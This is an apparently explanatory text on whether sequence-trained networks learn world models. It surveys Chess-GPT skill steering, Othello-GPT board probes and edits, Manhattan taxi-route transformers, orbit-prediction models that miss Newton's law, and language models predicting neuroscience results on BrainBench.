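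Adding the skill vector raised the score after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%, so the network must have been able to play better than it did. But about half of the drop in score remained, and Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open whether the network struggles with unusual positions or a better steering method would recover the rest.

The post compares this to an early criticism of GPT-3. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 answered three, and critics concluded that it understood nothing. But a nonsense question on a web page is probably followed by a nonsense answer, and GPT-3 expressed doubt about such questions when prompted to object to them. Simulator theory explains both cases the same way, since a poor answer may belong to the character that the text implies. Karvonen's experiment adds evidence from inside a network, which the GPT-3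 examples couldn't provide.

In ordinary games, adding the vector helped much less, raising the larger network's score from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting it reduced the score to 11.9%. A network can recognise strong play without being able to produce it, and Karvonen suggests that there was little room to improve because the average rating in the dataset, 1690, was already above the network's own level.

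This limits how far the experiment supports Sutskever's idea that a model could extrapolate from ordinary people to someone wiser than all of them. The skill vector points towards strong players whose games were already in the dataset. A closer test would be to train a network only on players rated below 1000 and see whether a skill vector could push it past the best of them. Decision Transformer, an earlier model that Zhang and colleagues describe as showing another form of transcendence, did something similar. It learned from sequences of actions labelled with how well they turned out, and it could outperform the best of them when prompted for a higher score. But those labels gave the model information about which actions had worked. A game record gives that information only through its final result, and most ordinary text doesn't include it at all.

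## The board inside a model trained on Othello moves

Karvonen's probe found an estimate of the players' strength inside a chess network, although the game records did not include that information. A network might also track the position on the board. The best-known evidence for this comes from Othello, a game with simpler rules than chess. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves and then looked for a representation of the board inside it.

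In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 8 × 8 squares, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour. Suppose a game begins E3, D3, C5. Black's move to E3 turns the disc on E4 black, White's move to D3 turns D4 white, and Black's move to C5 turns both D4 and D5 black. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, though D4 never appears in the list of moves. A person would have to replay the game to know which moves are legal next.

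### Training on lists of moves

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The network never receives the rules or a picture of the board, and the tokens don't indicate that B4 is next to C4 or that there are two players.

Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on 80% of a collection of 140,526 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship dataset was much smaller and also reflected strategy, so either difference, or both, could have caused the extra errors.

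In the random games, knowing the rules helps predict the next move, but knowing strategy doesn't. If eight moves are legal and equally likely, a perfect predictor has a loss of 3 bits. A model that can't rule out two illegal moves, and so spreads its probability evenly over ten, has a loss of 3.32 bits.

To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on test games it could not have seen.

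### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Nonlinear probes are small neural networks with a hidden layer, so they can detect more complicated patterns. The table gives the lowest error rate each type of probe achieved on any layer of the Othello model.

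| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear result didn't convince the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explains why in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). The moves determine the board, so a network that merely keeps a compressed copy of the moves contains all the information a probe needs. A powerful enough probe could compute the board from that copy, even if the network hadn't. The same kind of probe had a high error on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this explanation. But training might make the record of the moves easier to decode without the network ever computing a board.

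A linear probe is too simple to replay a game, so one that worked would be better evidence. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found one by replacing the categories black and white with "mine", for discs belonging to the player whose turn it is, and "yours", for the opponent's. Accuracy reached 99.6%. In the same tests, linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%, and always guessing the most likely content of each square at that point in a game gave 61.8%. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed.

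A small example shows why the first linear probes failed to detect disc color. Suppose one activation is +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another is +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc is black whenever the two signs match. A linear probe with weights a and b gives the two black cases scores of a + b and −a − b, which average zero. It gives the two white cases a − b and b − a, which also average zero. No choice of weights can therefore put both black cases above both white ones. A nonlinear probe succeeded because it can detect whether the signs match.

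The categories "mine" and "yours" suit the game because they let the network use one rule for legal moves, instead of separate versions for black and white. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens, and Nanda and colleagues also found some that gathered it only from the player's own moves or only from the opponent's. They warn that researchers who probe for categories that seem natural to people can overlook what a network represents.

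Even 99.6% accuracy should be compared with the score that simpler information would give. Someone who remembered who had played on each square, but forgot to flip any discs, would still get much of the board right. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls the score available from such simple information the floor, and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The ceiling for Othello is 100%, because the moves determine the board. If the floor is 61.8%, the score from guessing each square's most likely content, then the best linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed about 99% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and the best one for black and white closed about 35%. A floor that also used who had played on each square would probably be higher, which would lower both percentages.

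### Changing the board

Like Karvonen's probe for playing strength, these probes can't show that the network uses the information they find. Othello-GPT could store the board in one set of activations and predict moves without using them. To rule this out, researchers have to change the stored board and check whether the predictions change to match.

Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also use information that the change hasn't affected. The researchers therefore repeated the change in five layers before the network finished its prediction.

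They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors. Predictions made without the edit averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same edited boards.

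In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have memorised the right moves for it. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

The linear probes made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc with 0.02 errors. Adding each direction therefore changes the model's predictions in the way its label implies.

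Li and colleagues also used editing to find which squares each network relied on. They changed squares one at a time and recorded how much each change lowered the probability of a particular move. The network trained on random games relied almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal. The network trained on championship games also relied on many other squares, as one would expect if expert players consider the whole board when choosing moves.

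However, the network's predictions don't depend on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler check may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The researchers suspect the network combines several methods.

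### A collection of local rules

These experiments don't explain how the network computes the board from the moves. A person would update the board after every move. But a game can last 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to make the updates one after another.

In 2024, students in a training programme founded by Nanda proposed that the network instead combines many small rules, each about a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the students' examples. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often correct, because the new disc may have trapped the ones beside it. But the rule is wrong if White plays A4 to trap discs on a diagonal while B4 to E4 are black and F4 is empty. White then traps nothing along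 the row, so those discs stay black.

Mitchell describes another of these rules, under which B4 is empty if it does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. This is correct when someone plays A4 but becomes false if a player takes B4 later. Such a rule can work well in the training games without being a rule of Othello. The students found that individual rules were sometimes wrong or contradicted each other, but concluded that together the rules nearly always produced the right board.

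Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which made fairly accurate predictions by adding circles to circles. She doubts that such a collection could adapt to a 10 × 10 board. She is probably right, but the larger board would be an unfair test of Othello-GPT, which has no tokens for the extra squares and couldn't use them however well it understood the game. The edited boards don't settle the question either, because even a board that no game can reach consists mostly of familiar lines of discs, and rules that check one line at a time could handle it.

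To find out how much of the network follows such rules, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron, an individual unit within a layer. Each tree used a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active its neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern of discs that makes a move to a given square legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. These neurons therefore affect the predictions much as their rules suggest, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them. Singh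 and colleagues also mention 2025 work by Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't work as local rules.

Local rules may not differ much from a general method. One reader of the students' report pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a computer ran all the checks at once, they might look like unrelated rules, even though a few lines of code had generated them. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a short description could generate the network's rules too. The students' A4 rule is evidence against this because it doesn't apply in the same form elsewhere on the board, but one rule is not enough to decide.

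The students' proposal mainly challenges the idea that Othello-GPT has learned the rules of the game in a compact form. It is compatible with the evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation, because in the proposal the local rules compute the board.

### Other networks and other rules

Several groups have since repeated or extended the main result. In 2023, Hazineh and others found linear representations of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and the representations were stronger in deeper networks. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy for a linear probe on 1,000 new games, with almost no difference between the last three layers. Other researchers trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the board's layout.

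Separate probes for each square can't show whether the network represents "mine" the same way on A4 and F6. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses probes that treat squares and colours as distinct concepts. Structure shared between squares would suggest that the network represents the board more systematically than as 64 unrelated facts, though it might still compute the board with local rules.

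*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) includes Othello in a different kind of test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how several types of network tend to generalize when they learn a new task.

### From Othello to ordinary text

Othello-GPT is good evidence for the third premise of Sutskever's argument, that networks learn to model the process behind their training data. It also refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn only which tokens tend to occur together. But Othello is unusually easy to model.

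An Othello board has only 64 squares, each empty, black or white, so researchers can record its exact state after every move and compare it with the network's version. No one can do that for the events behind a newspaper article. Knowing the board also directly helps the network predict the next move, whereas a language model has less to gain from tracking all the facts about a situation, because the writer may never mention most of them again.

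*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the moves and the fixed rules of Othello determine exactly one board at every step. The diaries don't determine the number of rainy days, because a town with 30 and a town with 60 could produce the same entries. If the people recording Othello games left out moves they found dull, different games could also leave the same record, and the network could at best estimate how likely each possible board was.

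Uncertainty about the rules has a similar effect. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained some transformers on 40 million games from a mixture of Othello variants. The same moves can lead to different boards in different variants, so a model has to infer which variant a game belongs to, much as a model reading an unsigned review has to infer whether Nora or Paul wrote it. Even these games are simpler than most text, because each follows one exact set of rules.

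Othello records also contain no false reports. Every move in the 20 million training games was legal and happened as recorded, so the network never had to distinguish what happened from what someone said had happened, as a model trained on the sailors' letters and logbooks would have to.

Li and colleagues suggested two ways to move closer to ordinary language. One is to look for boards inside language models whose training text happened to include game records. The other is to generate sentences from a simulated world whose state the researchers know. They could then leave out some facts, add false statements, and check whether the network still represented what had really happened.

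## Street maps and planetary orbits: accurate predictions from a wrong model

Othello-GPT represented nearly the whole board internally, but a network can also make excellent predictions from a badly distorted internal model of its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with driving directions for Manhattan.

### Directions through Manhattan

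The researchers started with records of where New York taxis picked up and dropped off passengers. The records don't include routes, so the researchers computed them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route became a list of tokens: the starting intersection, the destination, compass directions such as "north" or "southwest", and an end marker. The list doesn't name the intersections along the way, so a network has to infer the taxi's location from the directions.

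Vafa and colleagues trained one transformer on shortest paths, one on paths that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street (to imitate traffic), and one on random walks through the streets. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the transformers generated for new pairs of start and destination were possible on the real map. The first transformer found the shortest path 97% of the time.

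The networks also passed tests like those researchers had used on Othello-GPT. The next turn they predicted as most likely was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases.

Legal predictions are weak evidence of a map, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the discs already played and gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

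They therefore designed tests that look further ahead. Suppose one taxi drives north and then east, another drives east and then north, and both reach the same corner with the same destination. The same onward routes are now possible for both. The compression test takes two such routes, has the network generate 30 continuations of one, and checks whether they are also possible after the other. A continuation counts as possible if the network gives every turn a probability above 1%, and a single mismatch counts as a failure.

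The distinction test uses pairs of routes that end in different situations. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states, guarantees that some continuation is legal after one route and illegal after the other, though the difference may take several turns to appear. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that exist on the real map, and recall is the share of the real differences that the predictions reflect.

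| Trained on | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 69% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | almost 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 52% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Some of the low scores in the first two rows may reflect the data more than a faulty map. The tests treat every legal turn as possible, but a taxi on a shortest path never drives around the block. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give a turn that led around the block a probability near zero and lose points for it. As with the diaries and the weather, the loss rewards matching the dataset, even where the dataset leaves things out. This doesn't explain the failures of the network trained on random walks, because its data included all sorts of turns.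 That network failed the compression test half the time, although it would have scored 100% if the test had looked only one turn ahead.

The researchers reconstructed the map implied by this network's routes by generating 6,400 of them and drawing the streets that would make them possible, using real streets wherever they could. The map included streets that left an intersection in one direction but led somewhere else entirely, and streets that would have to fly over others. Occasional slips alone don't explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

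The last column of the table shows how the networks performed when the researchers sometimes replaced a chosen turn with another legal one, like a detour around a closed road. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of the shortest-path network's routes failed. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so roughly a third of routes would include at least one detour, which suggests that the network rarely recovered from even one. With a 10% chance, fewer than one route in ten succeeded. The random-walk network did far better, with 74% of its routes still valid when three-quarters of its turns were replaced at random.

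Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello-GPT networks. The one trained on random games scored 98% or more on all three measures and kept making legal moves after detours. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, and with a 10% chance of a detour at each move, it completed only about 5% of games legally. In both domains, networks learned the rules better from random sequences than from purposeful ones, probably because random sequences include situations that a good driver or player avoids. In Othello, the small size of the championship dataset may also explain part of the difference.

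### Learning a new task from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), three of the same researchers reasoned that a network that has learned how a system works should be able to use that knowledge for new tasks. In their method, the inductive bias probe, they fine-tune a trained network on a small dataset consistent with a proposed model of the world and examine how the network extrapolates.

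One of their test systems, which they call a lattice, is a marker that moves along a row of up to five squares. The tokens are "left", "right" and "stay", and the marker starts on square 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2. The researchers gave each square a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 sequences with the labels of their final squares, and recorded which labels it predicted for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 random sets of labels and calculated two measures:

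Respecting state = P(same prediction | same square)

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different squares)

Different squares often get the same label by chance, so the researchers rescaled both measures so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. Both measures are necessary because a network that always predicts the label 1 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish any states.

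With five squares, every network trained to predict the next token always chose a legal move. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks scored higher with fewer squares.

In Othello, the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, the training gave no advantage on tasks about the board, but it clearly helped on more natural tasks. When the researchers trained both transformers to determine which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello moves was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

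The use of random labels may explain the network's score for distinguishing state. A network that represents each of the 64 squares will treat two boards that differ by one disc as similar and tend to give them the same label, which lowers this score even if it represents every square correctly. Random labels wouldn't explain the score of 0.70 for respecting state, because two orders of play that lead to the same board should always get the same label. The network's predictions must still have depended on how the game had reached that board.

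The researchers also found that the transformer was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. It scored 0.46 for distinguishing such boards and 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different legal moves. Every type of network they tested showed this bias, both in Othello and on the lattice. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

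This fits the training loss, which at each move rewards only what helps predict the next one. A transformer can also reread all the earlier moves at each later step, so it has less need to compute the whole board in advance. It may still represent the rest of the board, as the probes of Othello-GPT suggest, without using it for new tasks.

### Orbits without gravity

The most widely discussed experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* concerns planets. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

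F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would progress from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Newton's law of gravitation.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict a planet's next position, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

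They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the correct answer at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in every sample.

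Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no law. If the network's predictions were simply inaccurate, the method would probably fit the errors and find a different formula in each sample. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law, but weak evidence that it had learned five other laws.

The researchers' design mostly avoids another possible problem, which is that the network couldn't have known the forces. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so a list of positions reveals little about that mass. For our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. In the larger version, they gave the network two correct forces from each test system, after which only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on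 pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal the masses, and the formula was still wrong.

### Why the orbit network missed Newton's law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with a random list of numbers, so two neighbouring positions are at first as unrelated as two random words, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other. After training, the direction in these lists that best matched the true coordinate accounted for 86% of the variation. This was enough to show roughly where a planet was, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, a network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

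In a simpler task with a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues measured how this internal map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D. The unexplained share of the variation was approximately

0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoided the problem, but small errors grew as the network built on its own predictions, and the predicted planet often crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. At every dataset size, networks that used ordinary numbers with a tuned noise level predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens. Without noise, they could do worse than the token networks on large datasets, which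 may be why the original researchers found that tokens worked better.

Better predictions still didn't produce Newton's law. What made the difference was how many earlier positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two. If r(t) is the position at time t, Δt is a short time step and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

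When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two earlier positions, linear probes on its activations explained 99.9% of the variation in the force, compared with about 90% when it had 100 positions. The network with 100 positions instead represented the shape of the ellipse, including its length and width. Probes explained 99.8% of the variation in that shape, compared with about 90% for the network with two positions. The network with 100 positions had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue it, as Kepler might have done.

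The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Kepler's solution therefore had the lower loss. The simulated planets moved in ellipses, so this solution is correct about the orbits in the dataset and it's misleading to call it wrong. But it doesn't extend to forces or to paths of other shapes.

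This reply shows that a transformer can represent the force, but not that it would discover Newton's law unaided. Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of the law. They also simplified the problem by using one planet at a time, stars of equal mass and a single time step. Their linear probes don't show whether the network would use the force in a new task.

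### Changing what the network has to predict

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, also found that the training setup can matter more than the data. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 numbered states, where actions lead from one state to another according to a rule. In one world, "right" always undoes "left". They kept 5% of the moves out of training, choosing only moves that can be deduced from the rule and the remaining moves. For example, if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2.

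Networks that saw every state along a path learned the training moves perfectly but got the missing moves right no more often than chance. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. Detkov and Thomson then used the same paths but hid the states in the middle, so the network had to predict where two actions in a row would lead. Average accuracy on the missing moves rose to 96% for three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions that can come in either order, and pairs of actions that have the same effect as a third. It stayed at chance in worlds where repeating one action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

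Some missing moves could be inferred only after inferring another missing move. When the model was trained on paths of two actions, its accuracy was 95% on moves that took one step of inference, 49% on those that took two and 15% on those that took three. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy on two-step inferences to 95%.

The taxi routes also left out the intermediate intersections, so leaving them out can't be enough. The difference may be that Detkov and Thomson's networks had to output the state they reached, while the taxi networks mostly had to output the next turn.

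In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several tokens ahead. On artificial street maps, this made a network's activations more similar for routes that had reached the same place with the same goal, as the compression test requires. The average similarity rose from 0.22 with one token to 0.32 with four. But the training also encouraged impossible shortcuts. In a small example with only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, the model began to predict a street from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. The similarity rose to 0.38 when they added penalties that tied the longer predictions to the network's later activations and to the tokens it was predicting. They report that this method also produced more legal routes on the Manhattan data and made the network more robust to disturbances.

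### Tests on language models

Most of these networks are small and learned from one kind of sequence. The taxi networks were trained only on turns, whereas a large language model was trained on street guides, addresses, news reports and descriptions of the same corner from many directions. A language model could therefore have a coherent map of Manhattan even though the taxi networks failed to form one, but their failure shows that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish that it does.

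The few direct tests on language models gave mixed results. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the arrangement. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it should have accepted the same further statements after both, but it did so consistently in only 21% of cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports a small test of three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values without being told that they were forces. Most of their answers were poor. These models had certainly read about Newton's law, so they must have failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out the calculation.

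Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned language models with up to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 people with invented names. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never identified someone's grandparent correctly. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" were right 73% of the time, but these sentences nearly state the answer. The models did not learn from either phrasing that if Ines is Dana's parent, Dana is Ines's child.

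Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) got the best results in *From Word to World*, where they fine-tuned language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to simulate an environment. An agent, itself a language model, types an action such as opening a drawer, and the fine-tuned model describes what happens. In two structured environments, one with household tasks and one with science experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model's description matched the real environment exactly more than 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three examples and no fine-tuning, scored 77% and 73%, respectively.

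Li and colleagues also tested whether errors built up over many steps. They had agents complete whole tasks in the simulated environment, then replayed the same actions in the real one. In the household environment, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. The model also did well in rooms with new layouts. In a simulated online shop, the figure was only 67%, mainly because the model couldn't predict what a search would return. When each simulation began with real search results, the figure for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

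The simulations were less reliable for weaker agents, which took actions unlike those in the training data. Training on the behaviour of several agents helped, much as random walks helped the taxi networks. In the household and science environments, however, the model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of closed drawers. It had to keep track of a known world, which is easier than inferring a hidden one from text.

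### What it would take to pass

Someone who knows Manhattan well can decide where to go from a corner regardless of how they got there. They know that two corners are different places even if the same turns are possible at both, and they can find another way when a street is closed. They can also use their knowledge for a new purpose, such as choosing where to put a bakery. The tests in these studies measure versions of these abilities, and they compare networks with the exact map or law, not with people.

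Many people would fail the strictest versions of these tests. A commuter who has memorised one route may be lost after a single detour, and people often judge the same facts differently when the wording changes. Kepler would have failed the test on forces, since Newton published his law of gravity more than fifty years after Kepler died. A system can therefore fail these tests and still know a lot about its subject.

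A fairer test for Newton's law would use a case where continuing an ellipse and computing forces give different predictions. A comet that passes close to Jupiter leaves its old ellipse, so a network that only continues ellipses would get its new path wrong. A network that computes forces could get it right if it included Jupiter's gravity as well as the sun's.

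## Predicting experimental results and future events

A comet's path doesn't depend on what anyone expects, so it is a good test of a prediction. Researchers can similarly test language models by asking them to predict experiments and events whose outcomes shouldn't be in the training text. But the wording of the question may determine whether a model gives its own best prediction or the one a person would make.

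Cunningham's two prompts about Venus show the difference. If a model has learned a cycle in the old records that no astronomer noticed, it should repeat the astronomers' mistake when asked where Venus will be, but give the real position when it continues a record of observations. If asked whether the records contain a cycle, it should reply that none is known, but its predictions for many dates could reveal one.

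Cunningham offers this as a hypothetical and knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way. But he points to research from the 1950s onwards in which a much simpler method, linear regression, did. Linear regression multiplies a few measurements by fixed weights and adds up the results. It learned to predict from unfamiliar data better than people did, and it beat experts at clinical judgments that depended on a small number of facts.

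### Real and altered abstracts

An abstract, the summary at the start of a scientific article, describes what researchers did and then reports what they observed. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. The test pairs each abstract with an altered version that has the same background and methods but different results. The altered version might swap the roles of two brain regions, or report an increase where the original reported a decrease. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered abstracts, and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

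The researchers gave each model the two versions separately, after a line that addressed the model as a neuroscientist, and calculated the perplexity of each version. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the models didn't have to answer a question.

A model's choice between two versions of an abstract can depend on a very small difference in perplexity. Suppose the versions are 250 tokens long and differ in one word, and the model gives "increases" a probability of 0.3 and "decreases" 0.2. The loss on that word differs by log₂(0.3/0.2), or about 0.58 bits. Over the whole abstract, this changes the perplexity by only 0.16%. In practice, the altered word also changes the probabilities of later words, such as those in the conclusion.

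For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and a newsletter. They excluded 31 who failed simple attention checks, never gave the requested ratings, or admitted to cheating. The other 171 had about ten years of research experience on average, and each judged nine pairs.

On the 200 pairs that people had written, the neuroscientists picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the human average. The fifth of neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on a pair's subject scored 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and training one of the 7-billion-parameter models further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles raised its accuracy by three percentage points.

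Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the gap between its two perplexities. They ranked the pairs by this gap and divided them into 20 groups. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model, as it did for people. They call this calibration, but it is a weaker property than a model being right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It shows that a model is more likely to be right when the gap is larger, but doesn't give the probability that it is right for a gap of a given size.

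The models and the neuroscientists also found different pairs difficult. The correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between one model and another, but only 0.15 between a model and the neuroscientists. This makes it useful to combine their judgments. If their mistakes were completely independent, a typical model and a typical neuroscientist would disagree on about 42% of pairs, and the neuroscientist would be right in 28% of those disagreements. Someone who always followed the model would get that 28% wrong, but someone who followed whichever was more confident might get some of those pairs right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested this on the 100 pairs from GPT-4, where the gap between people and models was smaller. According to Luo and colleagues, the combination beat either alone.

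### Had the models read the answers?

The abstracts were already public when the models were tested, so a model might have been trained on some of them. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this with zlib, a file-compression program. If a model predicts a passage well but zlib can't compress it much, the model has probably memorised it. The researchers found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts.

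This check is weaker than it sounds. The researchers had full records of the training data for some models, and for those models the measure hardly distinguished articles in the data from articles outside it. They suspect that a model retains only general patterns from an article that it was trained on once. That may be true, but a clean result still can't show that a model was never trained on the abstract.

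Two other checks give better evidence that the models weren't just recalling abstracts from their training data. Abstracts from early 2023 were more likely than later ones to have had a draft online when developers collected that data, yet the models did no better on them. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience articles, leaving out drafts and all the test abstracts. They report that it still outperformed the experts, although in the title of their separate paper about this model they claim only that it matched them.

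If a model's training data includes text from after 2023, it probably contains many of the original BrainBench abstracts, so a high score today would be much weaker evidence that the model can predict results than it was for the models in the study.

### What a correct choice shows

Luo and colleagues tested whether the models recognised altered text only by its awkward wording, without using information about the brain. Accuracy fell a lot when the models received only the sentences that contained a change. It also fell when the researchers surrounded the results with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so the models had been using details of the particular study.

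Some of those details may give away the result, however, because scientists write abstracts after they know it. A team that found that lost sleep damages memory will probably open with reasons to think that memory needs sleep. A model could then pick the real version because the ending fits the opening. GPT-4 had instructions to avoid leaving such clues, but also to keep the opening sentences unchanged, so any hints there remained. The neuroscientists had the same hints, and the models still beat them. It remains uncertain how well the models would do with a plan written before the experiment.

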